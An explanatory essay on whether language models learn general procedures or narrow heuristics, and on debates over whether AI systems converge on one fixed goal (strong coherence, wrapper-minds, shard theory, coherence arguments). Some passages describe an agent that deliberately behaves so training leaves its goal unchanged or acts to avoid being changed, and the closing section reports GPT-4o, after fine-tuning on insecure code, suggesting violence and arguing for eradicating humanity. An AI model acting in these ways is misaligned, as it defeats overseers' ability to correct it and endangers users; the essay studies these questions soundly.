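A large network can hold many learned rules at once. The same parameters let a language model add numbers, translate and write recipes. It might do all of this with one general procedure or with many narrow ones. If the procedures are narrow, success on one problem is weaker evidence of success on a similar one, and a model that searches well in one task might not search at all in another.

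Researchers study whether a network has specialised parts by looking for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that together do the computation for a particular task. A module is a part with its own function that works largely independently of the rest. Two circuits can share components, so finding a circuit for a task doesn't show that the network has a separate module for it.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

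Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the arithmetic circuit in four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the later layers raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5%) were enough for the circuit to work.

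Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, a neuron may be active when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder after division, or contains a certain digit. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns like these.

In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the difference lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Such rules can combine to give an exact answer. In a simplified version, one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number with 5 in the tens place. Only 158 gets all three points, though no single rule picks it out and the model never subtracts digit by digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separate heuristics for the size and last digit of a sum in much the same way.

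To test whether the model uses these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% to an average of 66% on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the affected problems because several rules support each answer. When the researchers switched off neurons from many of the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

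Surprisingly, the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more applicable rules than the ones it got right, but together those rules supported the correct answer less strongly. This differs from a mistake in a general method, such as forgetting to carry, which would affect every problem that needs the same step.

However, small networks can learn general algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues cite several studies of networks trained only on modular addition. In the best known, Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a network represents numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the network's training data.

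The contrast may be partly due to how the models read numbers. Llama3-8B reads 226 as a single symbol, but the method taught in schools needs separate digits, so models that read one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method. Even Llama3-8B is only partly specialised. Three of the attention heads serve all four arithmetic operations, while about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation.

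### Skills learned in order of frequency

A network trained only on modular addition gets all of its updates from that task, while a language model gets relatively few from arithmetic, because each kind of input affects the gradient in proportion to its frequency. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of learning around such differences in frequency. They propose that a model learns in indivisible units, called quanta, such as a fact or an algorithm. In their theory, a model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

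The theory tries to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Number the quanta from most to least used, and let pₖ be the share of predictions that need quantum k. The theory assumes that pₖ is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. Suppose each prediction needs one quantum, and its loss is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

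L = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

For large n, the sum in brackets is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss minus a follows a power law in n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, it follows the same power law in network size. Each new quantum causes a sudden improvement on a few inputs, but there are so many quanta that the average looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least, while the average loss fell smoothly. The network learned rare subtasks slightly sooner than the theory predicted, so the average loss also fell faster during training than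 predicted.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss fell with size at a rate that implies an α of about 0.083. But on most tokens (words or parts of words), predictions improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. This fits the theory if most predictions need several quanta, but that assumption also makes the theory hard to refute. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

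They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate a shared skill. Some of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Under the assumed power law, group sizes should fall with an exponent of −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24. The difference is within the method's error, but that error is large. On the artificial task, the method gave −1.1 when the true exponent was −1.4.

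*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests instead that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, not one by one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantisation model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't rule out a general procedure. A planner that helped with many kinds of text would be a single, frequently used quantum, so the theory predicts that models would learn it early. But this prediction assumes that all quanta take up the same amount of room, and a general planner may need far more room than a rule about commas does.

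### What the experts in a mixture specialise in

Some language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation because most of the model's parameters are inactive for any given token. Training determines what each expert responds to, and developers don't usually assign experts subjects such as medicine or law.

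*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of this kind. Some experts in layer 24 specialise roughly by topic, with one responding to terminal commands and file paths and another to ingredients and steps in recipes. Others respond to grammar or wording, such as nouns and prepositions in superlative phrases, or to types of token, such as numbers in ranges and sequences. Several experts' specialities overlap, and at least three of them respond mainly to numbers.

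These experts mostly specialise in kinds of text, and a single task involves many of those kinds. A recipe contains ingredients, quantities and perhaps a superlative, so the router may send neighbouring tokens to different experts. The descriptions also summarise which tokens an expert receives, not what it computes from them. An expert for numbers in arithmetic problems might contain a general algorithm or another collection of heuristics. The division into experts is therefore poor evidence that a model has a separate procedure for each task, let alone a separate goal.

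### Small changes from reinforcement learning

If each skill had its own part of a network, training a particular skill might change only that part. Findings about reinforcement learning seemed at first to support this idea. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96% of their parameters were effectively unchanged, compared with only 6–15% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Repeating the training while updating only the parameters that had changed the first time produced almost exactly the same model.

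The number of parameters that changed depended more on the data than on the type of training. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the parameters unchanged. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7% unchanged when those answers were unlike the model's own.

Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models commonly store parameters in a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same. For example, a parameter of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its 16-bit value changes, which takes about 26 typical steps of 0.000003 in the same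 direction. Trainers often keep a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but the model computes its answers with the rounded values.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, criticised the original count because it treated any difference below 0.00001 as no change, whatever the size of the parameter. Using a count that adjusts for size, they found 36–92% of parameters unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) also attributes the sparsity to tiny updates lost in rounding, and finds that the amount of sparsity depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps.

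The visible changes tend to occur in the same places, which rounding does not explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55–60% of the parameters that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37–47% expected by chance.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation based on sensitivity. For each parameter θ, they calculate

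F = E[(∂ log π(y|x)/∂θ)²]

where the average is over the model's own responses. They prove that the expected gradient of θ is at most √F times a factor that depends on the training signal, so parameters with a small F get small updates. After "She drank a cup of", for instance, a parameter that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally has little effect on the choice between them, so this sentence adds little to its F. In a small model trained on mathematics, updating only the 0.1% of parameters with the largest F gave 85% of the improvement from full training.

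This still doesn't mean the skill is located in those parameters. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random 1% of a model's parameters with reinforcement learning can match training all of them, and that successful random sets hardly overlap. Zhang and colleagues found that random sets did much worse than sensitive ones, so the two papers disagree about how well a random choice works. But if several different sets are enough, the model could have learned the skill in parameters other than the ones that changed in a particular run.

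A sparse change to the parameters can also have a broad effect on behaviour. Suppose a layer multiplies 1,000 activations by a table of 1,000 × 1,000 parameters, and training slightly increases only the 1,000 parameters on the diagonal. Only 0.1% of the table has changed, but the output changes for every input that isn't all zeros. Mukherjee and colleagues found updates in nearly every table of parameters in the models they examined. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can alter a layer's output, and these updates had, on average, over 99% of the maximum possible rank. The share of parameters changed therefore doesn't show how widely a model's behaviour has changed, which has to be tested directly.

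### Uneven ability and the effect of scale

Users often find that a model answers one question correctly and then fails on a similar one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this as pockets of competence and holes of error. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

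Recent models also perform better on some kinds of task than on others. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents in several languages, with three attempts at each task. In languages other than English, Claude 4.7 Opus solved 83.2% of search tasks but only 73.0% of adaptability tasks. Tasks with ambiguous requests were the hardest for every agent.

A model can be uneven at a task because it is uneven at one of the intermediate steps. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained a network on an artificial task in which the right prediction depends partly on a sum that it must first work out from a board of records. The network learned to calculate this sum unevenly, which explained some, but not all, of its wrong predictions. The weaker push from the arithmetic rules plays a similar role in Llama3-8B. Such causes are harder to find in large models because researchers seldom know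 which intermediate steps a task requires.

A natural reply is that larger models and wider training will fill the gaps. The arithmetic study gives some support for this:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |

Llama3-8B is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B but far more accurate, except in division, where Pythia's result is inflated because half of the answers are 0. Nikankin and colleagues found collections of heuristics in all three models, so better training can make such a collection much more reliable without replacing it with a general algorithm. The larger Llama model nearly closed the gap in multiplication but was worse at division.

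*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues, from theory rather than measurements of real models, that training one ability on a limited budget holds back others unless they share structure. The quantisation model also implies that models are slow to close gaps in the rarest skills. With an α of 0.083, halving the loss above its minimum would take about 4,000 times as many quanta, though developers can speed up the learning of a rare skill by adding examples of it.

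Written reasoning may help more than size alone. A model that writes out a long multiplication needs its heuristics only for small calculations, which it has seen many times. The written method combines these calculations into a procedure that works for numbers of any length. Errors still accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 20-step calculation will be free of errors only about 82% of the time, unless the model checks its work.

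Comparisons between current systems suggest that stronger models may do better at most things but have the same relative weaknesses as weaker ones. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy outside English than open-weight agents did. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that their profiles differed in overall level but had broadly the same shape. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities, and planning was among the weakest.

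## Whether a model's goals belong to tasks or to the model as a whole

A model with many narrow skills could still use all of them for one purpose. Playing chess and translating contracts may involve very different computations, but a model might do both to earn money. Or it might play chess only to win and translate only to get the translation right. Knowing how a network's skills are related isn't enough to tell which is true. Much of the debate relies instead on arguments about what training favours and on comparisons with animals and people.

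### A single goal above everything else

DragonGod's term for the extreme case is strong coherence. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* describes it informally as having terminal goals that never change, where a terminal goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. More precisely, a system is strongly coherent if its decisions roughly follow the rule

a⋆ = argmax over a of E[U(s) | a]

Here a is a possible action, s is a state of the world that might follow, and U is a utility function, which gives each state a number for how good it is. E averages over the possible results of a. U has to be the same in every context and at all times, which is the demanding requirement.

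The model that minimises miles on a route request and pounds on a shopping request fails this test. Suppose it pays a £5 toll to save half a mile, and later adds three miles to a shopping trip to save £1. The user travels 2.5 miles further and pays £4 more than if the model had done neither. The two choices together are therefore a mistake under any U that increases with shorter trips and lower costs, even though the model searched perfectly in each task.

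*why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, questions the picture of a system whose outermost loop optimises for a single terminal goal and decides which abilities to use and when. In this picture, nothing the system learns can change the goal. nostalgebraist (2022) calls such a system a wrapper-mind in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*.

A wrapper-mind whose goal is to make paperclips might be excellent at chess, but that goal wouldn't explain its skill, because "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify how to play chess. A routine that aims at winning chess games would explain it. The same holds for more general abilities such as planning or guessing what other people think. So nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect an overall goal wrapped around these abilities, when the abilities alone explain the performance. People surpassed other apes without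 such a wrapper, and they often welcome changes in their goals, whereas a wrapper-mind would try to prevent such changes.

One possible answer is that general intelligence links different areas of life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives the example of someone who makes a chess move to win a game and so a tournament, then uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. nostalgebraist accepts that people plan like this but doesn't see it as evidence of a wrapper, meaning a single fixed goal that directs all their plans. The goal of this chain is to get milk, and the next chain may have an unrelated goal.

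Strong coherence differs slightly from the wrapper structure, because it concerns how well one function describes a system's decisions, while a wrapper is a part of the system that controls the others. nostalgebraist also cares more about whether the goal is fixed than about whether the system's preferences are consistent. The practical worry is that a wrapper-mind with a slightly wrong goal would keep it, whereas people could argue with or correct a system whose goals can change.

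### Values that depend on context

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, offers a different account of how learning systems come to have goals. When behaviour leads to reward, reinforcement strengthens the computations that produced it. Those computations then become more active in similar situations and influence what the system does there. Pope and Turner call such a computation a shard, and they treat values as a collection of these influences.

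In a toy model of gradient descent, two numbers (c₁, c₂) describe each context, and a shard's activity is the inner product w₁c₁ + w₂c₂. The weights start at zero, and each reward adds 0.1 times the current context to them. After ten rewards in a kitchen, described by (1, 0), the shard's activity is 1 in the kitchen, 0.8 in a canteen at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 in an office at (0, 1). A robot that had learned in this way to offer people food would do so in the canteen but not in the office.

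If the same shard is then rewarded ten times in the office, its weights become (1, 1). Its activity is now 1 in the kitchen, 1 in the office and 1.4 in the canteen. Shard theory therefore allows values to broaden. A computation rewarded in nearly every setting would be active in nearly all of them, and how local a model's goals are would depend on its training history.

Turner regards utility as a measuring stick that is useful in some situations. Somebody who cares about both dogs and diamonds might use it to avoid wasting resources that could bring more of both, but need not apply one utility function in every context. DragonGod extends the account from reinforcement learning to any process that selects systems for performance, including evolution and ordinary training by gradient descent. On this view, intelligent systems carry out the kinds of computation that correlated with good performance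 in the past, and have no fixed goal from which they derive their behaviour.

### One search routine or several

In *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, DragonGod preferred to speak of one algorithm with different targets, rather than several mesa-optimisers, to avoid suggesting rival inner agents. This leaves open how a network is built. The route-and-shopping model has two search routines, but only one runs at a time, so they don't compete. Another model could behave identically with a single routine that takes the quantity to minimise as an input. Researchers could tell the two models apart by disabling a routine, which would ruin only the routes or only the shopping in the first model, but both in the second. The objectives would be equally local in either model, so researchers can't infer the number of goals from the number of search routines.

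Two objectives can conflict when they apply to the same decision. Suppose a user asks for the best way to drive to three shops and buy everything on a list. One objective favours a short trip and the other a low shopping bill, so the model needs some way to settle the conflict. It might have learned a rule that always puts the bill first. It might also count each mile as a fixed cost in money, but only for this kind of request. It could do either without having a goal that covers its other tasks.

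### The argument that systems do not converge on one goal

DragonGod argues that strong coherence is not the natural end point of intelligence. The first premise is that the processes which produce capable systems give them values that depend on context and can change. People can write a program with a fixed goal for a simple virtual world, but according to DragonGod they don't know how to design a sophisticated system directly and can only find one by a process such as gradient descent. The second premise is that a system with changeable values won't choose to turn itself into a maximiser of one fixed function. DragonGod concludes that capable systems neither start out strongly coherent nor become so as they improve.

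Mammals are the main evidence, and good evidence, that selecting for one thing can produce many separate values. Evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an animal's genes that it and its relatives pass on. Yet mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these presumably spread because they helped with survival and reproduction. It is less clear that the same is true of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters directly, while evolution changes genes and leaves much of the brain's development to experience.

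A sceptic could also look for a fixed goal at a higher level. One commenter pointed out that something in the system has to determine which new values form in which context, and perhaps that process is the permanent goal. The commenter doubted that such a system would meet DragonGod's definition, and it probably wouldn't, because a rule for forming values can stay the same while the values it produces conflict.

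Language models expose a weakness in the definition. In the discussion of *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a reader argues that a model trained only to predict text is strongly coherent in one sense, because predicting well in one context never interferes with predicting well in another. Its utility function would cover every context but concern only the next word. If U can be that broad, a single function can describe a system with no long-term aim. The premise is therefore most plausible, and most relevant to AI risk, when U is simple and concerns lasting effects on the world.

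To support the premise about self-modification, DragonGod asks readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximiser, a pill DragonGod would refuse. If a person's values are complex and losing any of them would be bad, replacing them with one simple function would destroy most of what the person cares about. The argument is weaker if the function can be complicated, because it might then include everything the person values now.

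A person could also take the pill in parts. DragonGod would accept a pill to weaken a particular desire that interferes with more important values. A commenter replied that such a pill makes a person more coherent, and asked where a long series of these choices would lead. Such a series could make a person much more coherent, but each choice removes a particular conflict. A person with no conflicts left might still care about friends at home and accuracy at work, without a function that trades one against the other.

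The same commenter gave a more general reply. If some parts of a mind work together towards a result while others get in each other's way, the cooperating parts achieve more, so their influence should grow until they win over the rest. For example, suppose ten parts each push a decision with equal force. If four push north, three east and three west, the decision goes north, although most of the parts pushed in other directions.

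DragonGod answers that the parts don't have fixed weights. The four that agree in one context may be inactive in the next, where a different group decides. This answer works if each group influences only its own context, but a group that plans ahead can affect contexts where it will be inactive. For example, someone who puts their alarm clock across the bedroom in the evening overrides their own wish to keep sleeping in the morning. How much coherence spreads this way probably depends on how far ahead a system plans and whether it can predict its own later behaviour.

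Even if both premises are true, people or AI systems with changeable values could build a separate maximiser. A commenter notes that a designer can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal, even if this is inefficient. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to build a competent maximiser by design. The commenter expects that to change. AlphaZero already partly resembles such a system, since its developers placed a learned network inside a search that evaluates moves only by whether they lead to a win. It works in a small world with exact rules, which is the kind of exception DragonGod allows.

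### Whether varied training favours one goal

DragonGod's conclusion also requires that further training won't push a system from many values towards one. Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that it will. Ruthenis accepts that shard theory describes a real stage in a system's development but expects training to move systems towards the wrapper structure, even if they never fully reach it.

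Ruthenis argues that an agent trained across many complex environments, some of them entirely new, can do well in all of them only by pursuing the criterion that training rewards. On this argument, heuristics track that criterion only indirectly, through things that usually go along with it, and in at least one environment they will lead the agent away from it. Ruthenis agrees that heuristics are often the better choice, and that a calculator doesn't need to pursue anything to do arithmetic.

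Ruthenis adds that training would weaken any other goal the agent has. Suppose a racing agent likes to make a detour that uses a litre of fuel. The detour doesn't affect the result when the agent starts with plenty of spare fuel, but makes it lose when it has exactly enough to finish. If fuel is that tight in 5% of races, the agent loses those races, and training weakens its preference for the detour. Ruthenis expects that training in enough environments with scarce resources would lead the agent to use all its resources for R.

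A commenter who favoured shard theory objected that this confuses how an agent's motivation is organised with what the agent is motivated towards. A wrapper-mind that cares about something other than R, but understands that it should earn reward for now, could do as well in training as one that cares about R, so training couldn't select one over the other. If Ruthenis excludes every such case because the selection was too weak or the environments too similar, the claim becomes that selecting hard enough for an agent that pursues R will produce one, which is true but can't be used to predict anything.

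Ruthenis defended the idealisation, arguing that every additional environment gives more information about what R is, and that full diversity with zero loss would leave only R. The commenter replied that this information could end up in the agent's knowledge of the world instead of its goals, so an agent might know R exactly and still not care about it. In the maze example, adding many more mazes with doors of every colour would remove the ambiguity between doors and red things, but an agent could still reach doors for some further reason, such as to avoid being changed.

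Ruthenis then gave a more concrete version of the argument, which doesn't depend on perfect training. An agent has limited memory. If its environments vary enough, it can't store heuristics for all of them and has to produce new ones as it goes, so training must build a generator of heuristics. Training will strengthen this generator only when its heuristics earn reward, so the generator should come to work towards R or something close to it. Because old heuristics fail in new environments, the generator also has to be able to change or override them, which gives it control over them.

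The step about memory in Ruthenis's argument is less certain than it looks. Llama3-8B answers a huge number of arithmetic problems with overlapping rules, none of which is specific to a single problem. Varied problems quickly outgrow a table of stored answers, but rules that combine can cover far more cases, and Ruthenis doesn't say how much variety would be too much for them. Still, people do invent new methods for unfamiliar problems, so a model that could do everything people can would need some way to generate new methods too.

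### Whether a generator of heuristics would take control

The commenter agreed that capable agents would have such a generator but saw no reason for it to control the rest of the agent. A collection of local values could call it as a subroutine, store the heuristics it produces and continue as before. For example, one learned heuristic might be to look for a way back to familiar situations whenever the current one seems strange. This heuristic would call the generator only then, with a goal suited to the situation.

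A fixed goal might even get in the way. Suppose an agent has to win a race and has worked out that it needs to build a fast boat. From then on, it needs to work out how to build one, and thinking about the race at every step would be a distraction. If the environments vary as much as Ruthenis supposes, the generator will receive many different subgoals, and training would then favour a generator that works for any of them.

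Ruthenis replied that the generator can be general while the agent uses it for only one purpose. When the agent uses it in an episode to find better ways to win races, training strengthens both the generator and the habit of using it for that purpose. Training strengthens neither if the agent uses it to find better ways to drive in attractive circles, which earn no reward. After many episodes, the agent has a powerful generator but uses it only for things that help win races, such as building boats.

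Much here depends on whether reward is the only thing that updates the agent. Many reinforcement learning methods also learn a value function, V, which estimates the future reward from each state. They update the agent using the difference

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the immediate reward, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Suppose the agent gets no reward, γ is 1, and it moves from a state with an estimated value of 0.2 to one with 0.5. Then δ is 0.3, and training strengthens the action anyway. The commenter argued that learning with no signal except a final reward would be hopelessly slow for difficult tasks, so a capable agent will partly be shaped by its own evaluations.

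This weakens Ruthenis's argument but doesn't refute it, because the value function learns from the same rewards. If the agent keeps returning to attractive circles that never lead to reward, their estimated value should fall towards zero. The agent's own evaluations could remain independent of R for long only if they had another source or affected which experiences the agent has.

Ruthenis said the disagreement depends on whether a model could get better by standards of its own that differ from R before it is sophisticated enough to manipulate its training. If it could, for example by practising within an episode, Ruthenis would reconsider the whole argument and probably move towards shard theory. If it could not, its abilities should grow only as far as they serve something that correlates with reward.

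### Agents that stop being updated

Training might also become unable to correct an agent before it has refined the agent's goal. Training can't correct what an agent never tries, as with the robot that kept turning left at the fork. The commenter argues that this can happen at every level of ability.

In one example, a chess program trains against schoolchildren in two modes. In expert mode, it earns reward only for winning. In novice mode, it also earns a little on each turn when the two sides have equal material, to encourage fair play. The program soon learns to keep the material equal for a long time by looking a few turns ahead and avoiding any line that leads to checkmate. Reward in novice mode strengthens this strategy, which then prevents the program from learning to win in expert mode.

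Another imagined case is a chatbot that searches the web in English and therefore serves Chinese speakers badly. Their low ratings lead later reward models to prefer English, and the chatbot learns to steer conversations into English. The most extreme case is an agent that understands training and deliberately behaves so that training leaves its goal unchanged. In all these cases, the agent's behaviour affects which experiences it learns from, and R has less influence than its designers intended.

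A similar example shows that more training on the same R does not always help. Suppose R gives a large reward for taking drugs. An agent that always refuses to try them will never receive that reward, so training won't push it towards taking them. Ruling out such cases would require a guarantee that the agent will try every rewarding course of action, which nobody can give for an agent in the real world.

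Ruthenis conceded that an agent would eventually escape the influence of training but expected this to happen late. Ruthenis argued that learning to invent new methods requires curiosity, and that a curious agent should come across the behaviour that R rewards while training keeps adjusting the generator. Ruthenis and the commenter also disagreed about human evolution. Ruthenis argued that humans were hunter-gatherers under natural selection for most of their history, so evolution had plenty of time to shape how people plan. The commenter pointed out that people can still plan for whatever they like, and hardly anyone plans to maximise their genetic fitness.

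By the end of the discussion, Ruthenis was defending something closer to shard theory than the original claim. Ruthenis argued that a well-trained agent facing a new game would work out what counts as winning, adopt that as its goal and plan accordingly. Ruthenis took this as evidence of a goal that doesn't depend on context, since the agent reliably finds some version of "win the game". The commenter thought the part that chooses the goal looked just like a collection of shards, because it recognises features of the situation and suggests what worked in similar ones.

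I do not think the exchange favours a single fixed goal. Ruthenis's argument gives a good reason to expect a model's goal in each task to be related to what training rewarded in similar tasks, but the model could still have a separate goal for every game. For it to have one goal, something would have to compare results across games, and neither the need for a generator nor the way training strengthens the generator requires such a comparison.

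### Pressure from wasted effort

Inconsistent choices waste resources, and this could push a system towards a single goal even if training doesn't. Coherence arguments are mathematical arguments that a system with several goals does best if it gives them consistent numerical values and maximises the expected total. People concerned about AI risk have used them to argue that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning it will consistently act to bring about particular outcomes.

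Rohin Shah objected that coherence doesn't imply goal-directedness, because it is consistent with any behaviour. For any system, one can define a utility function that equals 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Even a creature that only twitches on the ground, which nobody would call goal-directed, maximises such a function. Similarly, one can define an energy function whose minimum is whatever output a calculator gives.

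Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that some utility function can be found to fit any behaviour, but argues that coherence may still make some behaviour less likely. More importantly, Grace argues that whether a creature is coherent depends on its actual preferences, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its actions. If those preferences conflict, the creature has a reason to change, even if its actions seem coherent to an observer.

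Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but this difference between the couples will probably lead to different behaviour later, when the second couple settle their argument and drive off.

Her example of a machine is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. Someone could say that the assistant likes agreeing to things, in which case it did well. But if it prefers a good membership and more money, it has spent an extra dollar a week on nothing and has a reason to correct how it weighs the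 two.

Grace identifies three ways this pressure towards coherence could act. The system may reform itself, whatever produces the system may select for coherence, or coherent systems may outcompete the rest. She expects this to make systems more goal-directed in most cases, because a system that stops working against itself has more effect. For instance, a creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value some exact sequence of trades.

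All three require something that detects the combined loss. Training on separate requests doesn't do this for the route-and-shopping model, because its training loss is already zero and no example compares the £5 toll with the £1 saving. The pressure would begin if developers scored whole errands, or if users compared their total bills and chose a different product. It would apply only to tasks that people evaluate together.

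Some apparent inconsistencies give an AI assistant no reason of its own to change. If it really values red balls more on Tuesdays, it is coherent for it to pay more for them on Tuesdays. But an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball has good reason to change the assistant after finding that it bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't made people coherent, and she gives the Allais paradox as an example. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. With amounts in millions, the first preference requires 0.11·U(1) > 0.10·U(5) + 0.01·U(0) and the second requires the reverse inequality, so no utility function over amounts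 of money allows both.

She also accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to something that has no preferences. In the discussion that followed, Shah said he had mainly meant to question this step. He agreed that a system with weak goals might come under pressure to pursue them more consistently, but thought that neither mathematics nor logic shows that an intelligent system must have goals.

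A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests a way to combine much of this. Capable agents may well be goal-directed, but their goals are influences that depend on context. Over time, these influences stop interfering with one another, at least where the agent cares a lot about the result. The agent doesn't need to start maximising one function everywhere, and doing so would conflict with its existing values. DragonGod broadly agreed, but had some doubt about calling such agents goal-directed. I find the commenter's position the most plausible, because it accepts that waste creates pressure to remove conflicts without assuming that this pressure reaches every pair of contexts.

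### Observations that would favour each side

The commenter who debated Ruthenis offered a test of an animal's goals. An animal that pursues food, safety and mates will usually increase its genetic fitness. Suppose it learns that it can clone itself. It should start making clones if its goal is fitness, but carry on as before if it cares about food, safety and mates for their own sake.

One way to test whether a model has an overall goal is to offer it a new way of achieving that goal that bypasses the usual local ones. For example, researchers could offer an agent trained on many games guaranteed wins in the next two games if it loses the current one. The agent should accept if its goal is to win as many games as possible, and refuse if its goal is to win whichever game it is playing. Researchers would have to make sure that the agent understands the offer. All three games should also fall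 within one training episode, since otherwise the agent might refuse only because it ignores later episodes.

Evidence from inside a network would help too. Ruthenis's view would gain support if the model used one representation of success to choose its aim in every game, and if editing that representation changed its aims even in games where nobody had tried the edit. Shard theory would gain support if the model used different representations in different kinds of game, so that an edit affected only similar games. DragonGod asked for such studies on large game-playing agents such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

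DragonGod also asked for demonstrations that systems become more coherent as developers train them for longer or make them larger, which is one reason to measure how consistent models' choices are. A trend alone would be hard to interpret, because a model can learn to avoid one damaging inconsistency without changing its other choices. A better experiment would train the route-and-shopping model on whole errands until it stopped wasting money on tolls, then test it on tasks that had never been scored together in its training, such as choosing between a fast courier and a cheap one. If the model put the same prices on time and distance as it did on errands, the effect of the pressure for coherence would have spread beyond errands. If it went back to minimising whatever the request mentioned, it would have learned only a rule about errands.

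## How far the effect of narrow training spreads

Researchers can test how separate a model's behaviours are by fine-tuning it on one narrow task and checking what changes elsewhere. If the model has learned separate rules and a separate goal for each kind of task, only its behaviour on the trained task should change. But if one disposition governs the whole model, the change should appear in every task. Researchers mostly examine behaviour rather than parameters, because even a sparse parameter update can affect every output. They usually train the model to do something harmful in one area, because harm is fairly easy to recognise in others.

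### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant writes code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to different and often worse behaviour on unrelated prompts.

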